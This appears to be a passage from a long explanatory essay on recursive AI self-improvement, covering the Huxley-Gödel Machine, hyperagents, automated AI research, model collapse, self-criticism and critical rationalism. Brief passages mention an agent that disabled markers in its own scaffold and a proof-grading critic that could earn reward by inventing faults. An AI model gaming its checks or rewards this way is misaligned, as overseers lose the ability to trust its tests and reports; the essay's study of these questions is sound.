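Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the assumption holds. They compared the measure each system uses to choose parents with the best score later reached by any of an agent's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by their own scores, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. So the defender in 2009 was partly right, but a high-scoring agent can easily be a poor parent.

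Their own system chooses parents by the results of the whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. What they would like to know is the score that the best agent in the clade will have when the search ends, averaged over the ways the search might go. They call this clade-metaproductivity and estimate it from the tests run so far:

estimate for agent a = tests passed in a's clade / all tests taken in a's clade

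Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 30 of 50. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%. But the estimate for each agent combines its results with its children's, which gives 22/60, or about 37%, for A and 38/70, or about 54%, for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B as the next parent.

To choose a parent, the system draws a number at random for each agent from a range of plausible values around the estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wide when the agent's clade has taken few tests, which gives new agents a chance of being chosen, and it narrows towards the end of the search.

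The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one on one more task. It creates one only if the number of agents is at most N^0.6 after N tests, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, runs every new child through a full batch of tasks, even if the child fails the first nine. Because the Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more tests to agents that do well, those agents also count for more in the clade's average. This brings the average closer to the score of the best descendant, which the average is meant to estimate.

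The new estimate's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate, so that the outcome being predicted wasn't part of it. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. With equal weights, the advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.512 against 0.406.

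This answers the 2009 objection only in part. The series ends because the search has a limited budget, and the successors' scores reflect the agents' ability to make good successors. But a new agent has no descendants, so at first the system can judge it only by that agent's own test results. The system must let the agent produce successors to find out whether it produces good ones. This works in an isolated test environment, where the search can abandon a bad branch. It is much less useful to an agent that must decide in advance whether to make a permanent change to itself, which was the case that worried Yudkowsky. Any fault in the tests also affects the estimate, since the descendants take the same tests.

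Wang and colleagues compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another self-improving coding agent. All three started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and could use 800 tests:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and used 517 hours of processor time.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% and used 1,231 hours.
- SICA reached 50.0% but ran into repeated errors after 360 tests.

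The first two scores differ by only two tasks. The saving in time is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also based a claim of "human-level" design on the longer run. They tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 40.1% of the remaining tasks, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer. The result supports the claim that the system can match a good human-designed scaffold on this kind of test. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the figures come from the system's own developers.

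Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the exact clade-metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that finding proofs uses no resources. A real Gödel machine has only one lifetime, and its searches for proofs take time. The theorem gives a reason to consider an agent's descendants, but its guarantee does not extend to a system that has to estimate their value from a few hundred tests.

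### Changing the improvement procedure and the model

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't rewrite the procedure that diagnosed its failures and suggested improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another modifies the whole program, including itself. This self-modification is a modern form of Good's "learning of type II".

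The change made little difference to programming. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. The change mattered more for other tasks, where skill at the task may not help an agent rewrite code. On one such task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, hyperagents reached a median of 71.0% on new papers over five runs, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0%. The original system reached 59.0% after people rewrote its instructions for this task, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The first hyperagent also scored 0%, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format.

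*Hyperagents* also offers a more direct test of an agent's ability to make a better successor. The part of the agent that makes modifications gets a fixed number of attempts, such as 50, to create better task-solving agents, and the score is how much the best one improves on the starting agent. The modifying part does not change during the test, so the score measures its existing ability.

The first hyperagent's modifying part produced a median gain of zero on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Modifying parts developed on paper review and robotics produced substantial gains, apparently because they had acquired general methods such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. Modifying parts from the original system produced almost no gains, even with instructions adapted by people. This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs,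 which the 2009 critic had thought tests couldn't establish. But it covers only 50 attempts on one new task. The language model and the tests were also fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say the results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

Other systems also change the language model itself by adjusting its weights. A better scaffold alone can only make better use of what the model can already do. *HELIX* (2026) describes a cycle that builds a scaffold for the current model, trains the model on successful runs and then builds another scaffold, because the changed model may need a different one. People still supply the tasks, the goals and the programs that check the results. *SIA* (2026) describes a similar method, which improves the scaffold until the gains level off and then adjusts the weights.

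*Evo²* (2026) reports better results than earlier self-improvement methods on three programming benchmarks. One model writes changes to the scaffold and diagnoses their effects, and training also updates the model's weights. The most striking gain, from 24.4% to 48.3%, reflects changes to the scaffold alone, because it was achieved with GPT-5 mini, whose weights are not open to outside developers. This figure is self-reported.

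Changes to a model's weights are harder to check than changes to the scaffold. A person can read an edited scaffold line by line, which is how Zhang and colleagues caught the agent that had disabled the markers. Nobody can yet read billions of weights this way, so a system that alters its model depends even more on its tests.

### How far this reaches AI research

Improving a scaffold is a small part of AI research, and unusually easy to automate because a program can score every attempt. Researchers also have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognize when an approach has failed.

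In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities with the questions behind two unpublished papers. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

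AI reviewers raised many of the objections to the drafts that the authors later made. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the experiments. In this case, the evaluator worked well enough, but the proposals were weak.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own methods. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced almost all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

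AI companies report a rapidly growing role for AI in their own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

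A large share of the work doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in speed. If the 26% were a share of total working time and each task had to wait for the one before, doing that part instantly would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take just as long. Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is consistent with this arithmetic but is again the company's own claim.

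Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. Their basic model follows two effects of better algorithms. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

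a + b × c > 1

The three numbers measure the effects of a 1% increase:

- a is the percentage change in the rate of algorithmic progress when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI.
- b is the percentage change in that rate when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage change in AI capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the total is 0.8. Each advance helps with the next, but growth still slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If b rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. A system can therefore improve itself with smaller and smaller gains, as Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code did. In this model, even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become hard enough to find, so Good's explosion is not certain.

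Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, they estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared.

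The estimate is uncertain, and the effect has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could weaken the effect again. AI might also become much better at the measurable parts of AI research without improving as much at other work. Any system that selects its own changes by benchmark scores runs this risk.

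## Criticism as a way to improve reasoning

A benchmark score shows that one version of a system did better than another, but not why. A criticism gives a reason to think something is wrong, which can also suggest what to change. The philosopher Karl Popper held that all knowledge grows through criticism, a view he called critical rationalism. The physicist David Deutsch applies this view to AI. Some supporters of critical rationalism conclude that no AI can improve itself to a higher kind of reasoning than people already have.

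### Guessing and finding errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's scheme for the growth of knowledge:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT is a tentative theory for solving it, EE is the attempt to eliminate the theory's errors, and P₂ stands for the new problems that result. Suppose a chess program keeps losing endgames. Its programmer guesses that it should give more weight to an active king, then looks for positions where this would be a mistake. The programmer finds that it is a mistake whenever the queens are still on the board. The new problem is how the program should recognize an endgame.

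This process does not show that a theory is true, or even probable. A single counterexample refutes the claim that an extra queen always wins, but no number of wins can prove it. A theory that survives hard tests is only the best one available so far. Popper also argued that people don't get theories from observations, because they need a problem and a guess before they know what to observe.

Observations don't provide a firm foundation either, since any report of one may be mistaken. Popper compared accepting a report to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreed rules and can later overturn. Experience may lead researchers to accept a report but can't justify it. They stop testing when they are satisfied for now. During any test they also have to take a lot of background knowledge for granted, although they can question any part of it later.

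Standards of criticism can themselves be criticized. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, writes that objectives are ideas like any others, which people create and improve as they search for knowledge. Popper's student William Bartley held that rationality itself is open to criticism.

An agent that used critical rationalism would not need the step that causes the Löbian obstacle, which is claiming that everything its successor concludes is true. It would keep a change because it knew of no unanswered objection to it. It would expect some of its changes to be mistakes, but critical rationalism gives no estimate of how many, and an agent that plans to make a billion changes needs one.

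### Refuting an idea without new data

Popper described four steps for testing a theory, and only the last necessarily requires new observations:

1. Check whether the theory contradicts itself.
2. Check whether it makes a claim that could be false.
3. Compare it with existing theories to see whether it explains more.
4. Test the predictions that follow from it.

The main difference between criticism and statistical testing is that a critic can object to a change by reasoning about it, without trying it out. For example, if the proposer adds a bonus for rooks on open lines to a formula for evaluating chess positions, a critic can object, without playing a game, that the formula's mobility term already counts the extra moves these rooks have, so the formula now counts the same advantage twice.

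Argument can also expose a fault that testing would hide, as when Lenat worked out how one of EURISKO's heuristics had earned its almost perfect score.

Statistical testing measures how much support an idea has, while criticism is used to decide whether to reject it. In the comments under *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a supporter of Popper explains that one unanswered criticism is enough to reject an idea, even if nine others have good answers. Critical rationalists assign probabilities to events but not to theories, because nobody can know in advance which theories people will later refute.

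This makes it hard to decide how to act under uncertainty. When two rival ideas both survive criticism, the same commenter suggests acting on the one that would do less damage if it were wrong, or the one that would be quicker to disprove. But many self-modifications could do great damage, so an agent also needs to know how likely each one is to be wrong. If "this might fail in a way nobody has thought of" counts as a criticism, the agent can never change anything. If it doesn't, the agent has no reason to treat a risk of one in a thousand differently from a risk of one in a billion. Several thousand tests would probably reveal the first risk.

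Criticisms can also be wrong. A reader commenting on *Any Good Criticism of Karl Popper's Epistemology?*, an online challenge to Popper's opponents, pointed out that an experiment refutes a theory only for someone who accepts the assumptions behind it. Popper agreed that one conflicting result is not enough in practice. When a coding agent fails a test, for example, the test may be at fault, as OpenAI found with many SWE-bench tasks. Critical rationalists reply that people can criticize the test too. That is true, but people still have to decide whether to doubt the test or the code first.

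Another reader defended a preference for simple theories. A model with three yes-or-no settings has 8 versions, while one with ten settings has 1,024. If the two models are equally likely at the start, and so are the versions within each model, each version of the simple model starts with 128 times the probability of each version of the complex one. A version of the complex model can become more probable only by fitting the data much better. The challenger replied that this argument relies on standards that also need a defence.

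That point is fair, but critical rationalists also have to choose which guesses to consider, and they have no method precise enough to program. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an online essay, admits that nobody can yet formally define "idea", "explanation" or "criticism".

### The argument that AI can't reason at a higher level

The same essay argues that AI can't improve itself beyond the human kind of reasoning. The argument has four premises:

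1. People create knowledge by guessing and criticizing. This method works on any problem, so people can create any knowledge that it is possible to create.
2. The ability is all or nothing. A method that worked on only some problems would be harder to build than one that worked on all of them. In the same way, manufacturers find it easier to put a general-purpose chip in a washing machine than to design a special one.
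3. An AI that can create some knowledge can therefore create all of it, as people can.
4. No ability to create knowledge could go beyond that.

An AI could still become smarter by learning, including learning how to think better. But it would do so the way people do, and would never have more potential to create knowledge than they have.

Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. Any computer with a suitable set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. He regards all thinking as computation, so he concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can, and that technology can make up any difference in speed or memory. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he used the same fact to argue that it must be possible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can think about anything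 people can.

But a person can run a program without understanding it. Someone with enough paper could carry out every step of a chess program and not know why its moves are good. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* itself describes a dog's brain as a universal computer that can't create knowledge. Universal computation is therefore not enough, so the argument depends on the first premise, that people can come to understand anything that can be understood.

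A commenter asked for proof of that premise, since human minds might have blind spots, or some ideas might be simple for a mind with a different design but hopelessly complicated for a human one. A defender replied that people have built nuclear reactors, though their ancestors had no idea how. The commenter answered that running half the race is not the same as winning it. The history of technology shows that human understanding reaches very far, but not that it has no limit.

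### Game-playing programs and robot scientists

The second premise is easier to test, because a machine that could create some kinds of knowledge but not others would refute it. One reader suggested AlphaZero as an example. This program from Google's DeepMind started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and mastered them by playing against itself. Defenders of the essay replied that the programmers had supplied the crucial knowledge by choosing games in which self-play works, and that AlphaZero couldn't even learn the rules. One added that a program able to work out the rules of any game "would be remarkable".

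DeepMind has since made some progress toward a program that can learn any game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presented MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without being told how moves change the board. MuZero had to learn this, while AlphaZero's programmers had supplied it. MuZero still had to be told which moves were legal in the current position, and it remains well short of that goal.

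Another reader's example was the robot scientists Adam and Eve. They form hypotheses about yeast, design experiments that could refute as many of these hypotheses as possible, and run them in an automated laboratory. According to this reader, the robots rediscovered known facts of cell biology and later found new information about genes, but they will never play the piano. A defender replied that anything able to form and test hypotheses could in theory learn the piano too.

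The robot scientists are a serious difficulty for the essay. In the comments, its author defines knowledge as information that solves a problem, and the robots' findings seem to meet that definition. The programmers could not have supplied these findings, because they didn't know them. If a defender replies that the findings aren't knowledge because the machine can't do everything else, the second premise becomes true by definition, and no example could count against it. Commenters made the same complaint when the author attributed everything animals learn to programs created by evolution.

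AI results from 2025 add to the difficulty. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used language models to propose programs and ran automatic tests to select among them. Their system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. The tests checked whether a program worked but gave no method for finding one. The system created new information that solves a problem, although it can work only on problems whose solutions can be tested automatically.

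Deutsch has a different standard for general intelligence: a thinker must choose its own problems. He discussed this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that solved quantum gravity (combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity) and could explain why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing.

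Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. A supporter of the all-or-nothing premise would answer that one real act of creation is enough to show general intelligence. By Deutsch's standard, solving problems assigned by people, however hard, is not evidence of general intelligence. But a system could become very good at improving software without meeting that standard.

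Deutsch also wrote in 2019 that the technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it would "have to be dropped" to create AGI. Progress in AI has since weakened that prediction. Developers first trained language models on such an objective, predicting the next word, and the models acquired many abilities that nobody had specified. That doesn't make them AGI, but it shows that training on a narrow objective can produce a broadly capable program.

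### What can be known, and how fast

Even if the argument is sound, it limits only what an AI could eventually understand, not how quickly the AI could come to understand it. An AI that reasoned exactly as people do, but a thousand times faster, could do a century of human thinking in about 37 days.

*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that faster hardware wouldn't matter much because bad ideas and missing knowledge hold people back more than slow brains do. A commenter challenged its author to a chess match in which both sides would run the same program, one on a 1990s home computer. Chess is a narrow case, but faster hardware helps with any problem that benefits from more search. Better ideas may well matter more than speed, but a faster thinker can try out and reject ideas sooner.

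In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast transcript, Deutsch argues that the need for experiments would limit how fast an AI could improve its hardware, since experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. The limit is weaker in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an idea in seconds.

Speed also affects how dangerous an AI might be. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that AIs would be no more of a threat than evil people. This doesn't follow from AIs and people having the same potential to create knowledge. Deutsch himself wrote in 2012 that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm.

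### Whether goals must be open to criticism

Deutsch's view conflicts with goal preservation because he thinks an AGI must be free to revise its goals. He also thinks nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state which thoughts it will never have. In his view, limiting its ideas in advance would remove the creativity that makes it general. The danger of bad goals would remain, as it does with people, and his remedy is to bring AGIs into a society that gives them rights and has a tradition of criticism.

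In Walker's transcript, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that a problem-solver may need unlimited knowledge, but asks why it would also need unlimited freedom to change its goals. Deutsch answers that in 1900 nobody could have foreseen that uranium would be a source of electricity, so a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. A creative machine would also have had to choose between steam, chemical and solar energy. Deutsch thinks it would need values to make that choice, and would eventually get stuck if it couldn't change them.

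This example supports Deutsch's claim about knowledge but not his claim about goals. A machine with the fixed aim of producing cheap electricity could switch from steam to uranium just by revising its plans, without changing that aim.

Deutsch's view suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's worry that no observation will reveal a corrupted goal. If people can criticize moral ideas by argument, as Deutsch believes, an agent could discover that its goal is wrong even if all its predictions come true. But the agent would judge the arguments by its present standards, which the same fault may have corrupted. Critics outside the agent could still see the problem, but they would need the power to correct it.

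### When a model can check its own answers

Language models offer a way to test whether a reasoner can improve by criticizing itself. Self-criticism is likely to work when checking an answer is easier than producing it and the critic doesn't make the same mistakes as the author. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The second condition is harder to meet when a model has learned a false formula, because it will probably use the formula both to solve a problem and to check the solution.

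The generation-verification gap measures how much a model gains by filtering its own answers. It is the accuracy of the answers that the model accepts on review, minus the accuracy of all its answers. If p is the fraction of answers that are right, and the model accepts a fraction a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, then

accuracy of accepted answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When it reviews its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% of all its answers, so the gap is about 22 points. If it accepted 90% of both kinds, 60% of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero.

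Now suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong answers come from a false belief that the critic shares. The critic accepts those 20 along with all 60 right answers, and rejects the other 20. Accuracy among the accepted answers rises from 60% to 75%, but repeating the review can't raise it further, because the critic accepts the same 20 errors every time.

Early experiments were discouraging. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions, review their answers and try again, without telling them which answers were right. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop each review once the model was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3%. Some earlier reports of successful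 self-correction had relied on this kind of help.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the generation-verification gap in several families of models. For some methods of checking, a version of the gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. There was little or no gap on factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained much, although a completed puzzle is easy to check in principle. When models trained on their own filtered answers, the gains stopped after two or three rounds and the answers became less varied.

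Finding an error also helps only if the model can fix it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models often fail to correct an answer even when someone shows them where the mistake is. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

### Trained critics, debate and self-play

Later work trained models specifically to criticize. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with a model that graded mathematical proofs and listed their faults. Human experts had graded a set of proofs, and the model earned a reward for matching their grades. But it could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults.

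A second critic closed the loophole by checking whether the listed faults were real. Its average rating of the first critic's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. A model then learned to write proofs and grade its own work, and was rewarded for admitting errors instead of claiming success. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, using a great deal of computing power to write and check many proofs.

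These are the developers' own results, but they show that the failures of 2023 were not permanent. The second critic also applies Popper's idea that criticisms can themselves be criticised. Mathematics is a favourable subject, however, because a critic can judge a proof from the text alone, whereas no critic could tell in this way whether a new drug works.

Models can also get outside criticism by debating one another. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 answer school mathematics problems and revise their answers after reading one another's. With nine responses per problem, debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested seven sets of questions and found that voting accounted for most of the gains credited to debate.

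They also proved that, in a simple model of debate, each agent's confidence in the right answer is a martingale, so on average the discussion doesn't bring the agents closer to the truth. In this model, agents change their minds according to how many others give each answer. The proof therefore leaves out the effect critical rationalists care about, that a good argument can persuade a mistaken majority. It applies to language models that merely follow the majority, and the experiments suggest that many models do this.

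Using a different model as the critic may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from the three wrong options of a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

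Self-play lets a model create its own problems as well as its own answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write and solve short programming tasks, while a Python interpreter ran the code to check the results. A model with 7 billion parameters gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests, without any problems written by people.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model without a checker for its answers. One copy of the model wrote mathematics questions that were difficult for the other, and the second copy trained on whichever answer it gave most often. A model with 4 billion parameters improved by 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But as the questions got harder over three rounds, the proportion of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes.

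### Models that train on their own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a mathematical reason why self-training needs outside information. Suppose a successor trains only to imitate its predecessor. Let Q be the probabilities that the predecessor gives to its possible outputs, and let R be the successor's. The successor's average training loss is

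H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the predecessor's output is, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q, and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor, which is no improvement.

With a limited sample, the copy also loses variety. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation simply copies the frequencies in N outputs from the last one, this chance falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. Suppose a chess program uses four openings equally often, so that two random games have different openings 75% of the time. If each version copies the frequencies in 100 of its predecessor's games, the expected chance after 100 generations is 27%. Eventually the program will use a single opening, which may not be the best of the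 four. Researchers call this kind of degeneration "model collapse".

A small amount of outside information can keep errors from persisting when a system learns from its own output. In the simplest model, each generation mixes a fraction α of outside data with the previous generation's output, which leaves 1 − α of the earlier error. If α is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original, so it approaches zero even though α does too. If α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Whether the error vanishes depends on the sum of these fractions over all rounds. Sample sizes must also grow fast enough that random errors don't overwhelm the correction.

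Outside information doesn't have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues count the rules of chess, a proof checker and a measurement of running time as outside information, because none of them depends on the model's own judgment. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games, but the rules determined who won. By the same reasoning, the Python interpreter in *Absolute Zero* supplied outside correction, but the majority votes in *R-Zero* did not.

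They make a stronger claim in their title, that self-improvement is "not near" without what they call symbolic model synthesis. This means building explicit structures, such as programs or equations, and testing them. A neural network that does this also counts, and they say leading AI developers have already adopted methods of this kind. They show mathematically that imitation alone is not improvement, but they don't show that systems which test their own proposals are far from improving themselves.

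A model can also learn more from the data it already has. Thinking can't add information about the world that the data don't contain, but it can uncover what is hidden in them. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of n positions, one of which is marked. If there are 1,024 positions, the list contains 10 bits of information about where the mark is. A reader who checks half of the positions has a 50% chance of finding the mark and learning all 10 bits. Otherwise, the reader learns only that the mark is in the other half, which is worth 1 bit. The reader learns 5.5 bits on average and can get the rest by checking more positions. Criticism can work the same way when it finds a contradiction between two of the model's existing beliefs.

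An outside checker is limited by its own accuracy. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that repeatedly generates data and retrains on the examples a verifier accepts. They proved, in a simple statistical setting, that the model's estimates eventually settle on the values the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates get there, but not their final values.

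Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 9. If a model starts at 7, its error will eventually shrink from 3 to 1. A model that starts at 9.8 may do better at first, because filtering removes some random errors, but in the long run its error will grow from 0.2 to 1. The final accuracy depends on the verifier, even if the model began with a better estimate.

The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. The digits became about as sharp as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, they degenerated badly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines how strict the verifier should be when no new real data are available.

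A system that keeps improving will at some point need a better evaluator. If it builds the new evaluator itself, it needs a way to tell whether the new one is worse. A proof checker can do this for mathematics, but Zenil and colleagues point out that science has no fixed test. Someone who investigates an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which apparent patterns are measurement errors. DeepSeekMath-V2 could train one critic to check another, but both learned from human experts' judgements of what counts as a fault in a proof.

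## Trusting one's own reasoning on the strength of experience

A system that builds a new evaluator has to judge that evaluator by its own existing standards. Philosophers know this problem from induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. If someone asks why past sunrises are a guide to future ones, the only answer seems to be that the past has usually been a good guide, and that answer itself relies on induction.

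### Using induction to examine induction

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that nobody can get out of this circle. People who wonder whether to trust their brains can look at how brains evolved and how well they work on various problems, but they have to use their brains to do it. An argument that started from no assumptions would persuade no one, because a listener with no rules of reasoning couldn't follow it. Yudkowsky advises examining every principle with everything one knows, changing any that fails, and then looking again using the improved principles.

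In a follow-up essay, *My Kind of Reflection* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that he had in mind an AI that considers rewriting the part of its code that performs induction. Suppose a chess program predicts its opponents' moves from their past games, and the proposer suggests giving recent games more weight. The program can check which version would have predicted last year's games better. This uses past performance to choose between two ways of using past performance, and it would be odd to forbid that. He thinks a well-built AI would need no special procedure for this, since its own code is part of the world, like anything else it studies.

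He limits this to the question of whether induction works. Induction's past success doesn't explain why it works, because that success doesn't explain why the universe is regular.

An agent with a bad rule can approve of it in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think an event becomes less likely the more often it happens. They keep using this rule even though it always fails, because they take its past failures as evidence that it will work next time.

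Laplace's law of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. A rule that has failed 100 times in a row therefore has a 1 in 102 chance of working next time. An agent that reverses the formula estimates that chance at 101 in 102, and every new failure makes it more confident in the rule. If the agent considers switching to ordinary induction, it will treat that method's long record of success as a reason not to switch.

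Some bad prior beliefs are mathematically impossible. An agent with infinitely many hypotheses can't consider each more complicated one more likely than the last, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But an agent could start out certain that the world has a fixed supply of sunrises, and so grow less confident each morning that the sun will rise again.

Yudkowsky doesn't count self-approval as evidence of reliability. If someone draws a map of a city from imagination and copies it four times, the five maps will agree perfectly, but that doesn't make them accurate. He relies instead on the reasoner's history. Natural selection would have eliminated animals that drew the opposite lessons from experience, so people have some reason to think their starting point is decent. He thinks this differs from circular logic such as a sheet of paper stating that everything on it is true. Evolution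 could plausibly have produced brains that track the world, while nothing connects the sheet to the facts. He admits he hadn't formalized the difference.

Trusting one's own reasoning because it has worked in the past is reasonable for people who already reason tolerably well. It doesn't help an agent whose rule for weighing evidence is corrupt, because that agent will also draw the wrong lesson from its own history. The designers of a self-modifying system therefore have to get the starting rule roughly right, and a later change that damages the rule may also leave the agent unable to notice the damage.

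### Bartley's version

One reader, Chris Hibbert, compared Yudkowsky's view with Bartley's pancritical rationalism. Neither view rests on a foundation exempt from examination.

Agassi, another of Popper's students, describes what Bartley's side gives up. The classical theory equated rationality with proof. Since no one could prove that induction works, Bertrand Russell suggested accepting some principle of induction on faith. Popper equated rationality with a critical attitude instead. Agassi concedes that this is a lower standard, but he thinks the standard had to be lowered because the sceptics are right about proof. On this view, a rationalist must still take on trust at least the possibility that rational debate leads to progress.

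Yudkowsky treats a rule's past success as evidence that it will work again, whereas a strict follower of Popper would say only that the rule has survived so far.

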